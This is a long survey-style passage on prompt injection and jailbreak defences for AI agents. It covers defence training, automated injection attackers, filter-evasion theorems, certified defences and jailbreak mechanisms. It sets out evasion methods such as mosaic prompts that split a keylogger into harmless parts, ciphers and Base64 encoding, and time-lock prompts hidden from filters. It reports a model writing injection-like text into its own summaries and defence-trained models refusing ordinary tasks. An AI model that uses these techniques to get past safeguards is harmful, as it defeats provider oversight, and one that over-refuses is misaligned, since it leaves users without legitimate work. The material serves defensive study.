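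SecAlign also trains on the bad answer. In the inbox case, each example would contain the conversation x′ with the hostile email, a preferred answer y₊ that summarises the mail, and a rejected answer y₋ that forwards it. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, give the loss, which for one example is

L = −log σ( β·log[p(y₊ | x′)/p₀(y₊ | x′)] − β·log[p(y₋ | x′)/p₀(y₋ | x′)] ).

Here p is the model under training, p₀ is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the summary has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the forwarding. The constant β, which Li and Zhao set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to the difference between the two logarithms.

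At the start, p equals p₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the summary and divides the probability of the forwarding by 100. The difference between the logarithms is log 200, or about 5.3, and the loss falls to about 0.46. Further training keeps lowering the loss, but it reaches zero only if the difference becomes infinite. The loss covers only the emails in the training set, so the model's response to any other email depends on what it has generalised from them.

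*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that StruQ and SecAlign both used injections that people wrote by hand or from templates. Meta's version of SecAlign does very well against simple attacks of this kind. In He and colleagues' tests, injections fixed in advance hijacked it on fewer than 1% of tasks on average, compared with 13.5% for the same Llama model without SecAlign training. They then ran a search program that rewrote each injection up to 248 times in response to the agent's behaviour. On 40 tasks, the program hijacked the trained agent in 12.5% of cases and the untrained one in 17.5%.

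*PISmith* (2026) describes a much more successful attacker, which is trained with reinforcement learning to write injections. Across 13 benchmarks, it succeeded against Meta's 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model 87% of the time on the first attempt and every time within ten attempts. He and colleagues' results come from different tasks, and the Llama agent they tested often failed at ordinary work, so some of their injections may have failed because the agent could not carry them out.

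### What the tokeniser can guarantee

The role markers in these schemes are more trustworthy than the behaviour they are meant to produce. The tokeniser, the program that turns text into tokens, can reserve certain numbers for these markers. In OpenAI's harmony format, for example, the start marker is 200006. If an email contains the characters of that marker, a correctly configured tokeniser encodes them like any other text, so only the developer's software can insert 200006. The tokeniser applies this rule to every input, and a mistake in it is an ordinary bug that the developer can fix.

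The model learned from examples, not from a fixed rule, to give little weight to instructions that follow a "tool" marker, so an attacker can look for wording that gets it to obey them anyway. Even an imitation marker typed in ordinary characters may help the attacker, because it resembles the start of a new turn.

The open model gpt-oss-20b uses the harmony format, and OpenAI trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy. In the test by He and colleagues, the search program still hijacked it on 37 of 40 tasks. After they trained it further on a varied collection of injections, the same search succeeded on only 4. This training changed the model's parameters and added no new checks around the model, so the improvement came from how the model responded to the text it read. The researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against another model, so neither figure is an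 estimate for typical tasks.

Teaching a model to respect markers also makes mislabelled text more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that once software gives text a privileged label, training leads the model to give that text more influence. Developers can easily mislabel text. Wallace and colleagues warn against the common habit of pasting a document into a prompt after the words "Summarize the following text", which puts the document at the same level as the instruction. They advise putting the instruction in the system message and the document in a separate message.

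### Can the model know who wrote a token?

Bhattarai and Vu argue that no amount of training can make a model always distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted text. They consider agents that receive both in a single stream and decide what counts as a command using only the content of the tokens and the model's own computation. They state as a theorem that, for any such agent, some text will make the model treat an untrusted passage as a trusted instruction with non-zero probability. In their proof sketch, they argue that a learned rule has to infer authority from features of the text, which an attacker can reproduce.

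They apply this even to a perfectly aligned model. Even if its only goal is to help its user, such a model "cannot verify token provenance because that information is not in its input". An email that plausibly describes what the user wants could therefore mislead it without changing its goals. On this view, aligning what the model tries to do is separate from security, which concerns what the system permits it to do.

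The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than the rhetoric around it suggests. "Non-zero probability" is a weak claim, since a language model gives every possible token some probability. An attacker needs text that makes the bad action likely, and the sketch does not show how likely the action can become or how much searching it takes to find such text. The sketch does explain why learned separation has no guarantee, which is enough to rule it out as a boundary in Bhattarai and Vu's sense.

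Defenders of training can reply that role markers do carry provenance. Bhattarai and Vu say that attackers can include markers in their text. But if the tokeniser reserves the markers, attackers can only imitate them. The input then reliably shows which channel each message came through, which is often all the agent needs to know. If the user asked for a summary, no email sender has the authority to order the agent to forward anything, whether the sender is a stranger or the user's manager.

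He and colleagues train agents to reason, before each tool call, about whether the latest result contains an attempt to redirect them and whether the call serves a goal the user authorised. The agent may use information from a tool result to pursue that goal but must not take a new goal from it.

The marker is no longer enough when the user delegates authority. If the user says, "Do whatever my manager asks in today's email," the agent has to obey the manager's email and ignore a forged one, though both carry the marker for tool results. Mail software can often check cryptographically which domain sent a message, and a developer could pass that result to the model in a separate field. The model would still have to apply it correctly every time. Even a verified email from an honest manager might include a forwarded document that contains someone else's instructions.

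Another reply is to mark the data inside the network as well as at the start of each message. A model normally converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends only on which token it is. Guo and colleagues describe a proposal by Tong Wu and colleagues to add a second learned embedding for the token's role. The model receives E(xᵢ) + S(rᵢ), where xᵢ is the token and rᵢ is its role, so the word "forward" is represented by different numbers when it comes from the user than when it comes from an email. Because the software assigns the role, an attacker who controls every word of the email still cannot change it.

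This takes the model outside the strict terms of the theorem, because its decision no longer depends only on content that an attacker can imitate. The model also no longer has to remember a marker from thousands of tokens back. But to summarise the email, the network still has to mix information from it into the answer, and the later layers learn from examples how far the role should limit that influence. A reliable label at the input therefore doesn't guarantee that the label will control the tool call at the output. Wallace and colleagues proposed role embeddings for future work as a way to instil the hierarchy better.

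A third reply is that people cannot verify the origin of most sentences they read either. An office worker who gets an email demanding an urgent payment considers the sender, the tone and whether the request makes sense, and usually judges correctly. A model can use the same clues. This is a good reason to think that training can make agents useful and reasonably careful, but it does not make their judgement a security boundary. Companies know that employees fall for fraudulent emails, so they often require a second person to approve large payments. The worker can also phone a manager to check, whereas an agent can use another channel only if its developer has provided one. And an attacker with access to the same model can test attacks on it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a particular employee.

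### A model's own summaries

Long-running agents raise a harder problem because they also read text they wrote themselves. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens, so when a task outgrows that limit, the software may ask the model to summarise the work so far and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that a model had written text resembling a prompt injection into its own summaries.

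A role marker can correctly show that the model wrote a summary of its earlier context, but it does not establish how much authority the summary should have. A model that ignores instructions in its summaries may lose track of what the user asked for, while one that obeys them can give a mistaken or hostile sentence authority it never had. Suppose an email claims that the user has approved forwarding the inbox, and the summary records "forwarding approved". Compaction removes the original email and its marker, so the model cannot tell who gave the approval.

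Wallace and colleagues rank the model's output below the user and above tool results, but a summary mixes material from all of these levels. Bhattarai and Vu describe a similar loss of source information as "provenance laundering", in which speculation in a retrieved document becomes a stated fact in a summary and later a premise for a recommendation. Software outside the model could keep the user's original request word for word and label the rest. But in the case OpenAI reported, the suspicious text came from the model, so filtering outside sources would not have been enough.

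### When defence training backfires

Some researchers think that training models to resist injection can make agents worse. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers have borrowed a method from chatbots that does not suit agents. A chatbot does harm through the text it produces, so refusing to produce it prevents the harm. An agent's action goes too far when it uses authority the user did not grant. For example, whether deleting an account is harmful depends on whether the user authorized the deletion.

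They conclude that training cannot teach this kind of safety, because A is absent from the text that the model reads. They show that nobody can judge an action from the action alone. But the model also reads the request, and it can infer a good deal about what the user has granted from a request like "summarise my inbox". A developer can state further limits in the system prompt. Models use this information badly. Li and Zhao cite a benchmark of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved, in which models stayed within the least authority needed on fewer than 15% of requests. This is evidence that models have difficulty learning to use the information, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

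Li and Zhao also make the testable claim that defence training can make a model less safe. Their main evidence comes from *The Autonomy Tax*, in which they compared two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with versions trained using StruQ and SecAlign. They tested the models as agents on 97 simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark.

The training severely impaired ordinary work. On the first step, before the agent had read any outside text, the original Llama model produced a valid action on 96.9% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for the StruQ version and 52.6% for the SecAlign version. Asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the SecAlign model replied that it could not access files, although its prompt listed tools for accessing them. Mistral's completion rate fell from 50.5% to 1.0% after SecAlign training.

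Li and Zhao explain this as shortcut learning, in which the model reacts to surface features such as the words "ignore" or "override" instead of judging the text's purpose. The choice of training examples may also contribute. In the SecAlign example that Li and Zhao print, the preferred answer declines to execute instructions in a file and warns about them. He and colleagues, however, describe SecAlign as preferring answers that serve the user's request. A model that learns to prefer refusals is likely to refuse too often. Meta's version of SecAlign, on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, took a valid first step on 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6%, close to the 86.6% for the original Llama-3-8B.

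The evidence that defence training reduced security is weaker. On 289 selected attacks, the original Llama model refused 82.7% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. But Li and Zhao had chosen 160 of those attacks because an original model refused them and a defended one complied, and the other 129 because they worked against several defences. Defended models were therefore bound to do badly. Some of the attacks also resemble jailbreaks, which StruQ and SecAlign do not train a model to resist. One, for example, asks for realistic dialogue about exploits for a novel.

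A separate test used 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Meta's SecAlign model refused 68.0% of the attacks when they arrived in the user's role, compared with 79.6% for the original model. When the researchers put the attacks in the role that Meta reserves for untrusted text, SecAlign also refused 79.6%. A developer only has to know that text came from a tool to put it in that role, although Li and Zhao object that developers would need to identify attacks in advance. In another experiment, Li and Zhao put every tool result in that role, and the agent completed 89.7% of its tasks.

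He and colleagues found another way training can go wrong, in work that the news site Help Net Security covered on 20 November 2026. They ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a fresh copy of each model on each attacker's injections, once with supervised learning and once with reinforcement learning. They then tested the trained models on 40 different tasks with three attacks that were not used in training.

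The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by whichever of the three attacks did best. Its last column shows a third collection, from an attacker that He and colleagues designed.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
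| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

In three of the four settings, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, calls the test small and tough. The difference is large only in the first row, and is one or two tasks in the others. The experiment compares trained agents with each other, so it does not show that training on PISmith's attacks was worse than no training.

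He and colleagues suspect that the automated attackers found a few tricks and kept repeating them. One trick is to tell the agent that the user's task is complete and then give it a new one. Both attackers earn rewards for variety, but the rewards measure differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's creators found that it could earn these rewards by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

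To test this, the researchers built PIPETTE, which uses a language model to describe how each successful injection works and condenses the descriptions into a list of 32 basic strategies. The attacker earns an extra reward for a successful injection that the current list does not explain. PIPETTE's collection against Qwen was the largest of the three, with 8,299 injections, and produced the most resistant agents, so quantity alone does not cause the problem. Variety is a plausible explanation but an unproven one, because the collections also differ in size and sampling, and nobody has checked the language model's scoring of strategies against human judgement.

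Training on injections also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's collection, the Llama agent completed 15.5% of these tasks, down from 40.2%. Reinforcement learning reduced performance less, but it gave the agent a reward of zero both for obeying an attack and for ignoring the attack but failing to finish the task.

He and colleagues added a reward for each token to separate these cases. They knew which text was the injection during training, so they could compute each token's probability if the agent were told to ignore that text and if it were told to obey it. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. In the inbox case, the name of the forwarding tool is more likely when the agent is told to obey, so it gets a negative reward, while the words of the summary get a positive one.

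With this reward and the checks before each tool call, the Llama agent completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks and the Qwen agent 65.0%, both slightly more than before any defence training. The search attacks succeeded on at most 4 of 40 tasks for each of the three models tested. Those attacks used a small, 4-billion-parameter model, stopped after about 250 attempts per task and had no instructions tailored to the defence. He and colleagues say that attacks with a larger budget might succeed on more tasks.

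## What can be proved about inputs outside training

He and colleagues could test their agents only with attacks that someone had built and that they had the resources to run. A proof could cover every input, including those nobody has tried. The second premise of the argument against alignment training is that training fixes a model's behaviour only on the inputs the developer sampled, and assessing it requires this kind of evidence.

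A finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify that a system is aligned over an unlimited range of inputs, according to a proof by Ayushi Agarwal cited in Großmann (2026), *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. The reason is simple: two models could agree on every prompt a developer tried and differ on the next. Testing alone cannot certify ordinary software for the same reason. Whether a trained model has dangerous inputs depends on how such models work, so every theorem on the subject starts by assuming something about the model, the filter around it or the attacker.

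### A rare behaviour and a long enough prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assume that the probability a model gives to a text s is a blend of two sources:

P(s) = α·P₋(s) + (1 − α)·P₊(s)

P₋ is an ill-behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. It is as if one of two authors had written the text and the reader had to work out which. The idea has some appeal because the training data includes both polite and abusive writing, and a model has to infer which kind it is continuing. In this picture, alignment training reduces α.

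A prompt changes the weights by Bayes's rule. After the prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

[α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)],

so an attacker wants text that the ill-behaved author would be much more likely to write.

Wolf and colleagues need two more assumptions. First, on text drawn from P₋, each further sentence must favour P₋ over P₊ by more than β nats on average, however long the text already is. (A nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.) Second, P₋ must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, meaning that its average sentence score, on a scale from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), never exceeds some negative number γ.

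Under these assumptions, they prove that some prompt of

(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε. The proof builds the prompt from P₋ itself. Sequences of k sentences drawn from P₋ favour it by more than kβ nats on average, so at least one sequence must do so. Once k is large enough, that sequence leaves P₊ with so little weight that the model scores within ε of P₋.

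Suppose training has reduced α, the initial weight of the ill-behaved source, to one in a million, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt adds one nat of evidence for that source. To raise the weight to 99%, the prompt has to raise the source's odds from about 1 in a million to 99 to 1, a factor of about 99 million. The natural logarithm of 99 million is 18.4, so 19 sentences are enough.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ill-behaved source |
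|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 19 | 99.4% |

The theorem's formula gives a slightly different number because ε is a gap in the behaviour score rather than a probability. With ε = 0.01, it gives 13.8 + 4.6 + 1.4 = 19.8, which rounds up to 20 sentences. If the developer makes α another thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only seven more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. With a system prompt that encourages good behaviour, the attack has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, each refusal by the model counts as evidence for P₊ that the attacker has to outweigh. If the developer samples n answers and shows the best one, the attack has to be (log n)/β sentences longer, or about five in the example when n = 100.

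They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable, sampled text from it and fed that text to the original. By their estimate, each sentence supplied about 20 nats, and the original model stopped behaving agreeably after roughly three sentences. Adding the default system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The prompts were short, but changing the attitudes a 2023 model expresses is easier than getting a current model to write working malware.

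In the same experiment, the version of the model without alignment training had a β about one-fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Großmann cites a similar argument by West and Aydin that a sharper distinction between good and bad makes a model easier for an attacker to invert.

### Whether real models fit the theorem

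The blend is a harmless assumption because any distribution over texts can be split into better-behaved and worse-behaved parts. It is a much stronger assumption that the worse part stays bad whatever text comes before it.

Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a thousand after any text, and a harmless one otherwise. Harmful sentences are always possible, but no prompt makes them likely. The theorem does not apply to this model, because the blend it assumes requires P(s) to be at least α·P₋(s). A run of harmful text, however long, must therefore have at least a fixed fraction α of its probability under P₋. In this model, each further harmful sentence makes the run a thousand times less likely, so no fixed α satisfies the requirement for runs of every length.

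The theorem requires α to be greater than zero, and the prompt length in its formula goes to infinity as α approaches zero. α is the weight of a source that stays bad, so it can be zero even though a language model's last step gives every token, and therefore every sentence, a positive probability. Developers could therefore aim for a model that returns to refusing however far a conversation has drifted. Llama 2 did not behave like that in the experiment. A newer model might, but its developer could not confirm this by measuring α, because there is no natural way to separate the two sources.

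The theorem therefore supports premise 2 if training leaves a persistent bad component in the model, however small. In that case, some inputs will bring the component out, and testing on ordinary prompts will almost never reveal it.

### Harm that no single answer contains

Like a filter, a model that decides whether to refuse a request sorts texts into permitted and forbidden ones. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study how well any such sorting can work when the rule concerns a text's meaning.

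For programs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which is also why input validation cannot recognise every harmful program. The theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory. It covers any property, such as stealing passwords, that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. Under these assumptions, no malware detector can be perfect, whether someone writes it by hand or trains it.

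Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but they cite antivirus companies' long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too. A filter can also avoid the theorem's limit by rejecting every program it cannot show to be safe. Such a filter would never let malware through, but it would block a great deal of useful code, so few customers would want a coding assistant that used it.

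They prove another result for texts of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that an encrypted forbidden text is still forbidden if the recipient can decrypt it. Under these assumptions, a filter that reads only the output must permit everything or nothing, because any innocent-looking output could be a forbidden text encrypted with some cipher.

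The theorem does not cover a filter that also reads the prompt, since such a filter can look for the instructions that set up the cipher. The proof also allows a cipher tailored to a particular forbidden text. An attacker who does not yet have that text could not design such a cipher, so real attackers have to use general-purpose codes. In one illustration, the user sends "doodqlpdovduhhtxdo", which becomes "all animals are equal" when each letter moves back three places in the alphabet.

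The most practical attack they describe needs no code at all. In what they call a mosaic prompt, the attacker splits a forbidden request into permitted parts and sends each in a separate conversation. To build a keylogger, malware that records what a victim types, the attacker asks for:

- an email in which a company asks the recipient to download an attachment
- a function that saves keystrokes to a local file
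- a function that emails the contents of a file to a remote server

A developer might reasonably want the model to help with each of these requests. The model could follow its rules perfectly in all three conversations and still give the attacker the parts of a keylogger. Better generalisation from the training data would not prevent this, because no single answer is a mistake.

The attacker still has to know how to divide the task and put the parts together. A model that can print the alphabet has, in a sense, supplied the parts of every dangerous document, but only someone who already has the document knows how to arrange them. Mosaic prompts therefore help people with some skill more than beginners. Großmann cites a game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues that points to the same dilemma. If a system cannot tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps honest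 users also helps malicious ones.

In the most extreme version, the model is allowed only two replies. In each question, the user asks it to work out the forbidden text, convert it to binary and report one bit, using one reply for 0 and the other for 1. At eight bits per character, a program of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. The attack works only if the model produces the same text each time and nobody checks the prompts for these instructions. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, instead of hoping for a better classifier.

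### A filter that is weaker than the model

Many providers screen prompts with a classifier that is smaller and cheaper to run than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof assumes that the filter's builders can send the model prompts but cannot inspect its parameters, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that it has to let ordinary prompts through. The speed assumption is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would also need to be aligned.

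Their proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the version Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

In a toy example, n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver must start with 2 and square ten times modulo 77, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. This amounts to raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to replace the exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16 gives the answer at once. With very large primes, the solver cannot find this shortcut, and the maker can set t to require as much work as desired.

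The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. A program that writes ordinary prompts needs random bits to choose between possible words. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and it produces a prompt that reads like any other.
3. The model works back from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

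A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

The weak point is the model, which Ball and colleagues designed to carry out the third step. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws cryptographers considered artificial have later caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract in 2016. Their theorem still gives no reason to think that commercial models decode messages hidden in the choice of words. An attacker could explain the decoding in the prompt, but a filter could then block prompts containing such explanations. The result is more convincing as a warning that if a model can do more work on a prompt than its filter can, the model may find a meaning that the filter missed.

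Ball and colleagues also prove that filters on a model's answers can fail, even if the filters have more computing time than the model. This proof assumes that recognising the harm takes an enormous amount of computation. They accept that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. In the inbox case, for instance, a program can check the address an email is being sent to.

Other software rewrites suspicious prompts instead of rejecting them. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) assume that the rewriting preserves the model's usefulness and that small changes to a prompt cause only small changes to the rewritten version. They prove that some prompts right at the threshold of safety must then pass through unchanged. Under stronger assumptions, some clearly unsafe prompts also remain unsafe after rewriting. The proof does not cover alignment training,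 changes to the model's architecture or defences that sacrifice some usefulness.

The theorem about prompt filters partly supports alignment training, although these results are sometimes grouped with arguments against it. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's internals cannot ensure safety. If whatever judges a prompt has to be as capable as the model, the model itself is an obvious candidate. That is a reason to train it to judge well, though it does not show that the training will succeed.

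### What certified defences guarantee

Some defences do come with guarantees for inputs that nobody has tried. They work by limiting what the attacker may do to the prompt.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called erase-and-check. Suppose a filter flags a plain request for malware as harmful, and an attacker tries to fool it by adding up to 20 tokens of gibberish at the end. The method runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of the versions is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, the method rejects it with any ending of up to 20 tokens. The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker found the ending.

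Erase-and-check is a large improvement on using the filter alone. Kumar and colleagues trained a small classifier that recognised all 120 harmful prompts in their test set, but an automated attack reduced its detection rate to zero by adding 12 tokens. Erase-and-check had a certified detection rate of 100% on the same prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. About 97% to 98% of harmless prompts got through.

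The cost rises steeply if the attacker can put tokens anywhere in the prompt, because the method then has to try every combination of deletions. Kumar and colleagues measured the average time per prompt with the small classifier:

| Added tokens covered | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 4.59 |
| 6 | 28.11 |

The harmless prompts in this test averaged only about 14 tokens. There are about 1.4 quadrillion ways to delete six tokens from a 1,000-token email. Faster versions that check only some deletions caught more than 90% of attacks in tests, but they lose the guarantee.

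Erase-and-check also protects only against text added to a request that the filter already flags. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewrites the request as a scene in a novel, translates it or splits it into harmless-looking pieces. The method is a poor fit for the inbox case, because deleting the attacker's text leaves the user's harmless request for a summary. The filter would have to flag the attacker's instruction, and the guarantee would cover only padded versions of instructions it already flags.

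Randomised smoothing, an older method from image recognition, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote of the classifier's answers. If the majority is large enough, one can calculate how much an attacker would have to change the image to reverse the vote. Such noise has no direct equivalent for text, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, because one cannot add a small random number to a word. Defences for text delete or replace pieces of it instead.

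One of these, SmoothLLM, changes a random share of the characters in N copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and goes with the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out its guarantee. If each altered copy has a chance a of defeating the attack, the chance that at least half of them do is

Σ C(N, t)·aᵗ·(1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

The calculation of a assumes that the attacker's added text stops working whenever at least k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two models with 7 billion parameters. The attack's success rate fell as more characters changed but did not reach zero. One of their fitted curves is 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%.

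They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. In their example, the attack is the last 100 characters of a 240-character prompt, and SmoothLLM changes 24 of the prompt's characters. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, a is at least about 0.93, and ten copies are enough to exceed their 95% target.

However, ε is an average measured over known attacks, and the certificate is valid only if ε holds for the attack that someone actually uses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the random changes. An adaptive attacker could look for text that survives them, and ordinary prose often will, since a model can read a sentence with a few typos. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that PAIR, an attack that works through the meaning of the prompt, would need a higher k than an attack made of gibberish. The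 certificate is therefore rigorous about the voting, but it relies on testing for what matters most to an attacker, which is whether the attack survives the random changes.

Kumar and colleagues also show that voting reduces the length of the endings that a guarantee can cover. A program that erases up to 20 tokens from the end and goes with the majority can certify against endings of at most 10 tokens, compared with 20 for erase-and-check. Work on better bounds continues. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the worst result that any model could give while matching the votes observed on the original prompt. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general, including those for models whose parameters are secret.

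A guarantee can also concern the model's output instead of the attacker's edits. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) considers models with a narrow job, such as customer support. Its method, VALID, puts an upper limit on the probability that the system produces text outside its subject, even when the prompt is adversarial. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues would rule out this kind of limit for a model with a persistent bad component. VALID works best where the permitted subject is narrow. A coding assistant has no such subject, because malware and legitimate security tools are both code.

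### Attacks that exist and attacks that people can find

An attack can exist without anyone being able to find it, just as every encrypted message has a key that nobody can guess in practice. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* argues that current architectures cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection. Even if that is true, defenders of alignment training can fairly ask how much work an attack would take.

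The theorems differ in how practical their attacks are. The prompt that Ball and colleagues construct is easy to make, but only the model in their proof is known to follow it. The mosaic attack works on ordinary models and needs no search, but it does need expertise. Wolf and colleagues' prompt is sampled from a source, P₋, that attackers cannot reach directly. Wolf and colleagues found that a model trained to misbehave can stand in for P₋, and anyone can train one from published weights. They also prove that if the evidence per sentence does not vary too much, most sufficiently long samples from P₋ will work, so the attacker doesn't have to find a particular text.

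The number of possible prompts offers little protection by itself. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token endings to a prompt, far more than the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ keys of a 128-bit cipher. But attackers do not have to guess blindly, because the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack uses the model's parameters to calculate which token changes are likely to bring it closer to complying, makes one of them and repeats. Kumar and colleagues report that 20-token endings found this way worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5, an old model whose parameters the attackers could not see, because endings that work on one model often work on others.

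An attacker trying to break a good cipher learns nothing about the correct key from one that is almost right. The certificates for erase-and-check and SmoothLLM cover only certain changes by the attacker, and a real attacker can make others. They don't show that finding a jailbreak takes more work than attackers can do.

### Whether approximate alignment is good enough

Großmann argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee, because a guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. The paper collects results on how hard such guarantees are to check. Verifying even simple properties of one common kind of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Agarwal proves that no procedure can always decide whether a system that can run arbitrary programs meets an alignment requirement.

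Großmann acknowledges that these results concern the hardest cases, and that a particular model or a narrow requirement may still be easy to check. Großmann also accepts that developers can solve some narrow problems, such as restricting an agent to approved actions, but claims that nobody can guarantee alignment across everything an open-ended system might meet.

People may rarely need such a guarantee, since society accepts that cars, medicines and banks sometimes fail, if the rate is low enough. Großmann agrees that many applications do not require perfect behaviour, but gives three reasons why rare failures may still add up to a serious risk. A system that people use millions of times will fail often even if each failure is improbable. One failure can spread, for example if an agent copies itself or influences other agents. And competition may favour systems that perform better at the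 expense of alignment, so the failure rate may not stay low.

How much the first of these reasons matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A hundred failures a day across all users of an email agent may be acceptable if each is a poor summary, but unacceptable if each is a leaked inbox. Großmann's reply therefore shows that a low failure rate is not enough by itself, but not that approximate alignment is never enough.

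A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how often an attacker will succeed, because the attacker chooses the input. Every copy of the agent has the same parameters, so an email that works against one inbox is likely to work against many others with a similar setup. The number of breaches then depends mainly on how long it takes someone to find the first email that works.

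## The record of jailbreaks

Users have looked for jailbreaks since OpenAI released ChatGPT, and developers have trained their models against the ones that became known. This contest is the main evidence for the fourth premise, that attackers choose their inputs after training and adapt them to the model. Adapting inputs helps attackers because refusal training does not make a model refuse every harmful request it can understand. Researchers can partly explain this failure.

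### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models, one of which is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these goals against each other. Some prompts tell the model to begin with an eager opening line, or set style rules that exclude the usual phrases of a refusal. These instructions look harmless, so the model follows them, and a refusal then becomes an unlikely continuation. To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues replaced the eager opening in one attack with "Hello!", and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers.

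The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 by encoding requests in Base64, which computers use to send files as text. Ciphers, translations and unusual output formats can work for the same reason.

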